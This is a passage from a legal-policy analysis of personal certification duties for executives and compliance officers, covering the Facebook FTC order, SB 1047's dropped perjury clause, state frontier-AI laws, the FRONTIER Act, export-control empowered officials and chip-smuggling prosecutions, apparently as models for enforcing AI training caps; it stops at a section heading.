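The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) is the best-known attempt to make a technology executive certify compliance. The agency alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 promise to stop misleading users about their privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and obey the new order for 20 years. The order identifies Mark Zuckerberg as the company's principal executive officer. A federal court approved it in April 2020.

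After each quarter, Zuckerberg and Facebook's designated compliance officers must certify to the FTC that the company has a privacy program that complies with the order "in all material respects". This statement is about a control system and has no knowledge qualifier. They must also certify that the company "is not aware of any material noncompliance" with the rules for that program that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC. This second statement is limited to what the company knows, and the order specifies that Zuckerberg acts solely in his official capacity.

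The order also settles what the signers may rely on. Zuckerberg "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" three sources:

- his personal knowledge
- sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff who run the privacy program
- his review of summaries of the company's quarterly privacy reviews, and of material issues in its reports on data incidents

The word "entitled" gives him in advance a defense that other executives have to argue for in court. "Solely" goes further and appears to relieve him of any duty to look elsewhere, which is close to the opposite of a reasonable inquiry. Because the list still includes personal knowledge, clean sub-certifications would not help him if he knew they were wrong. Each yearly certificate covers the whole order, including the ban on misleading users, but the sub-certifications behind it cover only the privacy program.

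The FTC also required safeguards beyond these signatures. An outside assessor approved by the agency examines the program every two years and may not rely primarily on management's attestations. Facebook must keep any document that contradicts or calls into question its compliance, which would help show what people knew. It may remove a compliance officer only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. Outside app developers must certify each year that they follow Facebook's rules, and those who fail to do so lose access to user data.

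FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement. In excerpts that JD Supra published, he objected to "blanket immunity for Facebook executives" and argued that the company could still decide how much privacy users deserved. The immunity was for past conduct, since the settlement resolved all claims that officers and directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019. Zuckerberg therefore gave up little by agreeing to sign future certificates on such protective terms.

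The assessor's first report, which the company submitted in July 2021, found that the program's foundations were in place but that its gaps and weaknesses required substantial further work. In May 2023, the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to set up an effective privacy program. It proposed a stricter order that would bar Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. The public version, which has many redactions, does not allege that Zuckerberg or a compliance officer signed a false certificate.

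The wording helps to explain why such a charge would have been difficult. Meta (2024) replied that the order required a program with certain listed components, not an "effective" one, and quoted Chopra's complaint that the settlement had no benchmarks for effectiveness. The company also argued that an assessor hired to find gaps will naturally find some, and that it had since fixed them. If Meta's reading is right, the first half of the certificate could be true even if the program had many gaps. The second half was even easier to defend, because Meta had arguably disclosed the gaps by sending the assessor's report to the FTC. When a rule's meaning is this uncertain, it is hard to prove that an executive knowingly lied about complying with it.

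The courts have so far dealt mostly with who may change the order. In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2024) saw no reason why due process should shield Meta from an order it had agreed to. MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025) reports that a year later the same court revived Meta's challenge, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government was still asking the lower court to let the FTC proceed. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told the judge that only his court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement. More than five years after the assessor's report, the two sides still disagree about who decides. A cap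 on training would be easier to interpret than a privacy program, but a developer could delay enforcement with the same kind of dispute, and the model would be finished long before the dispute was resolved.

### The compliance officer's signature

Zuckerberg's compliance officers sign alongside him, and since 2022 the Department of Justice has wanted the same from companies that settle criminal cases. In March of that year Kenneth Polite, then head of its criminal division, said prosecutors would consider requiring both the chief executive and the chief compliance officer to certify, at the end of a settlement's term, that the company's compliance program was reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations and was working effectively. The commodity trader Glencore accepted this requirement when it pleaded guilty in May to foreign bribery. The certification form made the certificate a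 statement to the federal government, so a knowing lie in it would be a crime.

Many compliance officers disliked the idea. They rarely control the budget or the sales staff, and they feared the signature would make them the obvious scapegoat when someone else's misconduct came out. Good candidates might also refuse the job, or leave before the certificate was due.

Polite, who had been a chief compliance officer, replied that the certificate was meant to empower compliance officers rather than punish them. Because the company needs the signature, the officer can insist on seeing all the relevant information and having problems fixed before signing. The chief executive must also sign, which makes it harder to blame the officer alone, and an honest mistake is not a crime.

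This is a fair answer as far as the criminal law goes, but the officer's bargaining power depends on being able to refuse to sign. HealthSouth lost a finance chief who would no longer sign and had a new one within weeks. A company can also replace a compliance officer who refuses, unless something prevents it, as the rule on removals in the Facebook order does.

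## Perjury and false-statement penalties in AI safety laws

Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, exposing the executives who signed to criminal penalties. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty before the final vote. State AI safety laws passed since then fine the company instead.

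### SB 1047 and the fear of prison

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the bill as it stood in March, which was its most demanding version. That version required a developer to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model would be hazardous, for example because it could help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer had to certify this determination to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, before training began. A developer that made a good-faith error still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

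By June the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as something less than certainty. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text of June 5, contained three certifications under penalty of perjury:

1. Before training, a developer that claimed an exemption from most of the bill's duties certified the basis for its claim.
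2. After training, the developer certified how it had tested the model's capabilities and what it had found.
3. Every year, the developer of a model without an exemption certified that it had complied with the bill's safety requirements. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign.

The annual certificate was the only one with a specified signer. It had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the developer's safety plan would fail to prevent harm.

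Opponents claimed that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could be imprisoned just for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model, and wrong predictions about its performance are not perjury. Under California law, a person commits perjury only by willfully stating as true something they know is false.

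Wiener was right about honest mistakes, but careless signers may still be at risk. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as a knowing falsehood. A chief technology officer who sincerely but wrongly believed that the company had run its safety tests would be innocent, but one who had no idea might be guilty if they certified, without a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge," that it had.

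On August 15, 2024, Wiener removed the perjury penalty from SB 1047. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state attorney general, and that the bill no longer created new criminal liability. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. A senior officer still had to sign, and California's existing law on false documents still applied. The same amendments limited the bill's civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If neither occurred, a company whose officer signed a false statement would have faced little risk of a penalty under the bill itself.

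Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The perjury clause had already been gone for six weeks, so the veto is weak evidence of whether a bill with criminal penalties could pass.

Brookings suggests that removing the penalty might not have mattered much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions. But the threat of a penalty can influence the person who has to sign, as it did Weston Smith at HealthSouth before prosecutors had charged anyone.

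### What makes a statement a crime

American federal law has two general offenses for lying to the authorities. Both are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code and ordinarily carry up to five years in prison.

A person commits perjury under Section 1621 if they take an oath and then willfully state something material that they do not believe to be true. Section 1746 lets a written declaration replace the oath if the person signs and dates it and declares "under penalty of perjury" that it is true. An AI executive could therefore commit perjury in a form submitted online, without appearing before a judge or a notary.

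Section 1001 makes it a crime, in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement or conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. It requires neither an oath nor special wording. A perjury clause on a certificate sent to a federal agency therefore does not raise the usual maximum sentence, but it reminds signers of the risk and makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not take the form seriously.

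A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or could influence, the decision of the body that receives it, whether or not it does. If a company reports that its largest run used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations when the true figure was 1.4 × 10²⁶, the error is material under a cap of 10²⁶ even if the inspectors never believed the report. A wrong job title on the same form probably isn't material.

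The statement also has to be false, and a misleading answer that is literally true is not perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. The Court said it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston had not answered the question and to ask again.

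In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court took a similar view of section 1014 of Title 18, which forbids false statements to banks and certain federal agencies. It unanimously held that the section does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had taken three loans from a bank, totaling $219,000. After the bank failed, he disputed a bill for about $269,000 and said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him under section 1014. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether a jury could find that Thompson's words were false in context. Judges may well read the word "false" in section 1001 the same way, although that section also covers "fraudulent" statements and concealment.

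An AI executive could use the same gap. "No run on our declared clusters exceeded the cap" can be literally true even if a run on an undeclared cluster exceeded it. A lawyer can press an evasive witness in court but can't question a certificate, so drafters of the certification requirement have to anticipate evasions. They could prescribe the exact wording, which would prevent the signer from choosing a narrower sentence. They could also ban misleading statements as well as false ones. Congress has done this in many other statutes, as the Court noted in *Thompson*.

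### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

An executive can also commit a crime by hiding information, even without signing a false statement. In November 2016, Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, testified under oath to the FTC, which was investigating an earlier data breach. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again and taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers.

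Uber did not tell the FTC. Sullivan arranged for the company to pay the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws. He also had the hackers sign agreements that falsely stated that they had taken no data. A new chief executive made the breach public a year later.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

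Sullivan's case shows that prosecutors don't need a new AI law to prosecute an individual executive. But they relied on circumstances that might be missing after a forbidden training run: a federal investigation was pending, the hackers had committed a felony, and Sullivan had taken active steps to hide it. If the manager who approved the odd electricity bill realizes that the company has broken the cap but says nothing, and no agency is investigating, obstruction and misprision probably don't apply. The manager's silence would be legally risky only if some law required a statement.

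### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers, meaning companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. All three states put their heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model.

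| Law | Takes effect | Maximum civil penalty | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No named executive |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No named executive |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The lead auditor |

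New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. California's law contains a nearly identical ban. The word "misleading" covers the kind of half-truth that the Supreme Court held was not perjury in *Bronston v. United States*.

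These bans do not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law. In this respect the bans are stricter than the perjury clause that Wiener removed, since ordinary carelessness is not perjury. But the penalty, a fine on the company, is much milder.

The fines are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's June text would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeated violation. For the models it covered, the 10 percent cap would have been at least $10 million. In both New York and California, the ban on misleading statements about risk applies to every frontier developer, but the clause that sets the fines refers only to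 large ones, so a smaller developer could break the ban without facing the fine.

The AI safety law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, made Illinois the first state to require annual audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a guide by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the lead auditor must sign the audit report to certify it. The audit tests whether the developer followed the required procedures, such as writing a framework and keeping to it, but not whether its models are safe.

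The auditor's signature is the closest thing in these laws to a personal attestation, but the auditor is an outsider who relies on what the developer provides. The penalties that Levi and colleagues list fall on the developer. Neither an engineer who hides a log from the auditor nor an executive who tells the engineer to hide it signs anything.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register with the state and name points of contact. Developers can be penalized $1,000 a day for false information in a registration. The contacts only have to answer inquiries and do not attest to anything.

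Individuals could still face charges under more general laws. In New York, for example, it is a crime to knowingly file a document containing false information with a public office. An employee who filed a false incident report could probably be prosecuted under that law, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves obligations under other laws in place. But prosecutors would have to show which employee knew the report was false, and a required signature would identify a person to investigate first.

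### Bills and promises in Washington

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would replace most of these state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targets. The bill would probably also stop states from later requiring executives to certify their company's risk management.

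Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in the report it publishes with a new model. The bill copies the good-faith exception from the state laws, but the exception would rarely apply here, because a developer that knowingly misleads others is seldom acting in good faith. The company would pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a court applied that rule to a false report that stayed online for a year, the maximum penalty would be $365 million, which is large enough to matter even to the biggest developers.

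The bill requires the lead auditor to sign the annual audit report, and a senior official of an independent verification organization to sign a separate assessment of the largest developers. It does not require any developer's executives to certify anything.

The bill does contain one serious crime. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce may order its developer to suspend or restrict the model's training, release or internal use. Anyone who willfully violates such an order, or willfully directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A chief executive who tells engineers to continue despite an order could be prosecuted. Prosecutors should find willfulness easier to prove than in most fraud cases, because the company would have received a written order naming the model.

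However, the Secretary can issue an order only after learning about the danger. An executive who keeps a dangerous model secret avoids the order and the ten-year offense. The bill provides only civil penalties for the concealment itself. Section 1001 would fill part of this gap, because large developers would have to send the Department of Commerce summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in one could face five years in prison. The summaries would resemble quarterly attestations, except that nobody would have to sign them.

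In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that addresses the harm AI systems cause, rather than what executives tell the authorities. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley promoted the idea at a Senate hearing on September 30. His position is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*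 (2026).

It is unclear how far existing law covers such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, could apply to AI companies. That law mostly punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so it is hard to apply to a developer whose agent broke into one without instructions.

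Trahan has taken a civil approach. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Such lawsuits could make companies more careful about the products they release, but they would do little to enforce a cap on training. A run that exceeds the cap may not injure anyone for years, and no one could sue until it did.

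On September 29, 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal risk controls, independent audits and oversight of safety by company boards. The accord carries no penalty. It also differs from an attestation because the signers promised future conduct and did not vouch for anything that had already happened. A broken promise is hard to prosecute as a lie, since the person may have meant it at the time.

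### Whether executives should be personally liable

Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues that company fines are just another expense, and that executives stand to make billions from risky decisions but lose nothing personally if the public gets hurt. They can already be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors, but not for releasing a system they know to be dangerous. In his experience, personal liability makes leaders look for risks that are not on any checklist and insist on hearing about problems before managers downplay them.

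This is a plausible account of how liability works, and Tsetis has experience to back it up. But his own industry, supplements, is covered by food and drug law and so works under the stricter standard of *United States v. Park*. Tsetis would have AI executives answer for risks they knew about, warnings they ignored, safety teams they underfunded and problems they hid. That milder standard might not make executives search for bad news, which is the effect he values most.

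According to Brookings, some commenters on SB 1047 warned that an ambitious prosecutor could use the bill's perjury clause against companies. An executive who expects an acquittal may still dread the investigation, and a certificate about the "nature and magnitude" of a model's hazardous capabilities, like the one SB 1047 required, gives a prosecutor wide discretion.

Criminal penalties could also make disclosures less useful. A safety researcher who writes a candid estimate of what a model might do will sometimes be wrong. If an executive has to sign that estimate under penalty of perjury, the company's lawyers will probably replace it with something vague enough to be legally safe. Incident reports have the same problem, because the FRONTIER Act and the New York and Illinois laws generally require them within 72 hours, when the company may still be working out what happened. The civil rules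 suit such judgments better because they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A perjury penalty is easier to justify for lies about facts the signer can check, such as the size of a training run.

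## Empowered officials in export control

A US company that wants to export weapons needs a license from the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. An "empowered official" inside the company has to sign each license application, and the regulations protect that employee's right to refuse. Kenneth Polite argued that a compliance officer's signature gives the officer bargaining power, and the written right to refuse is meant to secure that power.

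The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Empowered official* (2022) requires the official to work directly for the applicant or a subsidiary, in a position with authority over policy or management. The company therefore can't appoint an outside lawyer, or a junior clerk who would sign without checking. It must also give the official written authority to sign.

An empowered official must understand the export laws and the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking them. This requirement should make applications more accurate, and it probably helps prosecutors. Arms-export crimes require willfulness, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was illegal. An ordinary employee might plausibly claim ignorance of the law, but an official whose post requires knowing it would struggle to do so.

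Finally, the official needs independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, to verify that it is legal and that the application is accurate, and to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse", so the company may not demote the official or cut their pay for refusing. The right to inquire is just as important as the right to refuse, because an official who cannot see the contract will rarely have grounds to refuse. This right covers everything about the export, whereas Mark Zuckerberg's certificates to the FTC rest on a closed list of sources.

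### One application, from engineer to regulator

Suppose a company makes thermal sights for rifles, and a foreign distributor orders 500 of them. The application might proceed like this:

1. An engineer determines that the sight is on the US Munitions List, which covers the items that need a State Department license, and describes it.
2. A sales manager collects the purchase order and the buyer's account of who will use the sights. For more sensitive equipment, the foreign buyer and user also sign a promise not to pass it on.
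3. The empowered official checks the papers, asks questions, and signs the application or refuses.
4. The State Department reviews the application, often with the Defense Department, and approves it, attaches conditions or rejects it.
5. Customs officers can check the license when the sights leave the country.

If the official refuses to sign the application, the company cannot get a license, and shipping the sights without one is a crime. The official does not have to accuse anybody or contact the authorities.

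A sales manager who still wants the deal could get around the official in several ways. Shipping Solutions, a company that sells export software, notes that an exporter appoints "one or more" empowered officials, so the manager could take the application to a more accommodating one. The manager could also press the engineer to classify the sight as a civilian product, ship it without telling the official, or find a pretext to have the official replaced. The simplest way is probably to name a false end user, because the official would then sign in good faith and see no reason to use the right to refuse.

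The State Department may catch a deception that the empowered official missed, although its reviewers start from the same misleading papers. American embassies check some foreign buyers, and the department can revoke a license without prior notice under the rule reproduced on FindLaw.

### Who pays for a violation

The arms export rules, as posted on CustomsMobile, make it a crime to willfully break them or to willfully include an untrue statement of a material fact in a license application. They also cover omitting a material fact needed to keep the application from being misleading, so the kind of half-truth that saved Samuel Bronston from a perjury conviction would not be safe here. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, four times the usual maximum for perjury. eCFR's *Past violations* generally bars people convicted of export crimes from getting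 licenses, which could end a career in the industry.

A person can go to prison for export violations without having signed a license application. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave graduate students from China and Iran access to restricted data and took project documents to China. The university's export control officer had correctly warned him that the work was restricted. Roth never applied for a license, so she could not stop him by refusing to sign an application. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge the university.

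When violations are spread across a large company, the company usually pays the penalty rather than any individual. In 2024 the defense contractor RTX agreed to a $200 million penalty to settle 750 alleged violations of arms export rules. The State Department suspended half of it on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance, and required the company to hire an outside compliance officer. The settlement did not penalize any individual.

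### Voluntary disclosure

RTX had reported all of those violations itself. The arms rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) "strongly" encourage such voluntary disclosure. The company notifies the State Department, investigates, and normally sends a full account within 60 days. An empowered official or a senior officer certifies that the account is true to the best of their knowledge. The department may then reduce the penalty, but only if the report arrives before the government learns of the matter some other way. A company that delays could lose this chance if an employee or competitor reports first.

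The Commerce Department, which licenses exports of most civilian goods with military uses, gives more definite credit for disclosure. In serious cases, its guidelines halve the maximum starting point for the fine if the company disclosed the violation. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the deal, so a company that illegally exports $10 million worth of servers risks $20 million if it hides the violation and $10 million if it reports it. A company that cared only about the expected fine would stay quiet if it thought the chance of discovery was below 50 percent. Commerce may also impose a heavier penalty if the company deliberately hid a significant violation, but this matters only if someone discovers it.

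The prospect of avoiding criminal charges may give companies a stronger reason to report violations. In 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory chemicals. With help from a MilliporeSigma salesperson, a man posing as a member of a university laboratory had bought the company's products and shipped them to China with false export documents. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Diversion Using Falsified Export Documents Yields Jail Time* explains that the company came forward before its own lawyers had finished investigating. It then gave prosecutors the documents they needed to search the suspects' homes and devices. The buyer went to jail, and the salesperson also pleaded guilty.

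Voluntary disclosure therefore sets the company's interests against those of its guilty employees. That could be useful under a cap on AI training, because a developer that discovered a false attestation would gain by exposing the signer. It would work less well if the signer were the chief executive, who would have a say in whether the company reports the violation.

### Smuggled AI chips

The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China under its own regulations, which do not require an empowered official. The penalties for individuals are similar, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a willful violation. Under the U.S. Code, a convicted person can also lose export privileges for up to 10 years. The statute requires anyone who has certified a fact to Commerce to report any material change as soon as they learn of it. A similar duty would help with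 attestations that would otherwise be accurate only on the day they are signed.

By December 1, 2026, American prosecutors had named 14 defendants in five cases involving Nvidia equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California server maker. In March, prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, who was also a senior vice president and board member, along with Steven Chang, a general manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors accuse them of using a Southeast Asian company as a front for Chinese customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a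 few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance team did much of what an empowered official is supposed to do. As the front company's orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes prosecutors' allegations that Liaw and Chang then worked to have the holds removed. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data center space for all its servers.

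The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. During an audit in August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at one site, but prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

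Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose chief executive said in a letter (Supermicro, 2026) that the scheme had deceived both the authorities and the compliance team. The FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) is more critical, as its title indicates. Both views have some merit, since the team was suspicious enough to intervene but apparently couldn't keep its holds in place.

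Exporters often ask a buyer to sign a statement of who will use the goods and for what. The Justice Department (2010) described one such Commerce form from an earlier case that warned that false information could bring criminal penalties. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants and the front company's executives together prepared false records about the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders. The Justice Department's announcement does not identify a signer, and none of those executives is among the three defendants. A signed statement deters less when the signer lives abroad and prosecutors may never reach them.

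Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Tampa group that used a supposed real estate company to buy 400 chips and send them through Malaysia and Thailand. A Houston group labeled its chips "adapter modules". In October, federal agents arrested a California business owner over servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

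In some cases, there was no license application to refuse. EconoTimes reports that shipments in a Los Angeles case had valid-looking papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not require licenses at the time. In November 2026, Commerce announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States.

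### What the right to refuse adds

If officials have a duty to sign applications but no protected right to refuse, an official who doubts an application must risk either prison by signing or their job by refusing. A protected right to refuse is meant to remove the risk to their job. It also forces the sales manager to satisfy the official before the deal can go ahead. At Super Micro, such a right might have made it harder for executives to overrule the compliance team, but it would not have exposed the dummy servers.

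It is unclear how well the protection works in practice. The section on empowered officials only defines the term, with no separate penalty for a company that punishes a refusal and no procedure for the official to claim compensation. An employer can also retaliate in ways that are hard to prove, such as passing the official over for promotion two years later.

Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), the governance adviser Adrian Balfour calls this normal, but asks whether the board or Huang will have the power to hire and fire the officer and set their pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the role to be mostly ceremonial and thinks it could give Huang more freedom by creating a false impression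 of oversight.

Huang testified to the Senate on December 3 that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China or would do so (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). With these two knowledge qualifiers, the statement could be true even if customers had diverted thousands of chips, as long as Huang believed that Nvidia had not suspected them. An official with the right to inquire into any aspect of a sale would have less excuse for such a narrow statement.

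There appears to be no public count of how often empowered officials refuse to sign, although the rule dates to at least 1993, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). One reason is that a refusal produces no application, so the State Department has nothing to record. The rule also does not require the official to report the refusal, and a colleague could later sign the same application without the department learning of it. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret. Few refusals could mean that officials are afraid to refuse, or that sales managers drop doubtful deals because they expect a refusal.

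A refusal also binds only one seller. Nvidia stopped selling to the Singaporean data center company Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterward, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation into the company.

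At an AI developer, an official's power to stop a training run would depend on when the signature is due. If the developer needed a license before every large run, one official could stop a run by declining to apply, just as an empowered official can stop an arms export. Under a quarterly attestation, a refusal would still alert the authorities, but only after the run had started and perhaps finished.

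## Facility security officers at cleared defense contractors

A facility security officer runs security at a private company that holds US government secrets. Unlike an empowered official, who can block an arms export without having to report anyone, the officer works under a duty to report. The company must tell federal authorities about breaches, suspicious approaches and even doubts about its own staff. The officer is on the company's payroll, so the post resembles that of an embedded compliance officer.

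### How a company gets a clearance

Under the rule in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a company needs a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor its application for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most such companies, then checks that the company has a record of lawful conduct and isn't under too much foreign control. If the company passes, it gets a facility clearance. Employees who handle classified information also need personal clearances.

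The company must fill three posts, normally with US citizens, all of whom need clearances:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and is usually the chief executive, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*. This person appoints the other two and cannot delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate.
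- The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified information.
- The insider threat official runs a program to spot employees who might steal or leak secrets.

One employee may hold more than one of the three posts. At a very small firm, the owner could hold all three and would then have to report his own violations.

### What the company must report

eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* has a long list of events to report, including these:

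| Event | Who receives the report | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism | The FBI, with a copy to the security agency | Promptly, by phone if necessary and then in writing |
| Adverse information about an employee with a clearance | The security agency | The rule sets no deadline |
| Loss or exposure of classified information | The security agency | An inquiry begins immediately, and a report follows promptly if the inquiry confirms the loss |
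| A cyber incident on a classified system | A designated Defense Department office | Immediately |

Adverse information is anything that reflects badly on an employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the employee may not be able to protect secrets. The rule also incorporates a government directive that requires employees with clearances to report certain behavior by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or illegal drug use.

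Suppose an engineer notices that a colleague has paid off large debts and has started printing classified designs late at night. The engineer tells the security officer, and the company reports both facts without having to prove theft. Courts have held that the colleague cannot sue the company for defamation over a report that the rule requires. DCSA's *ISL 2011-04 Revised* reminds contractors that they must report even if the colleague is about to leave. Otherwise a company could let a suspect resign quietly and pass the problem to the next employer.

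After a confirmed loss, the company's final report names the person mainly responsible and describes any disciplinary action. It also indicates whether that person deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or has a pattern of carelessness.

These duties fall on the company and its cleared employees in general. The reporting section sets no fine or prison term for a security officer who fails to report, although knowingly lying to the agency would be a crime under the general federal law on false statements.

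### The annual self-inspection

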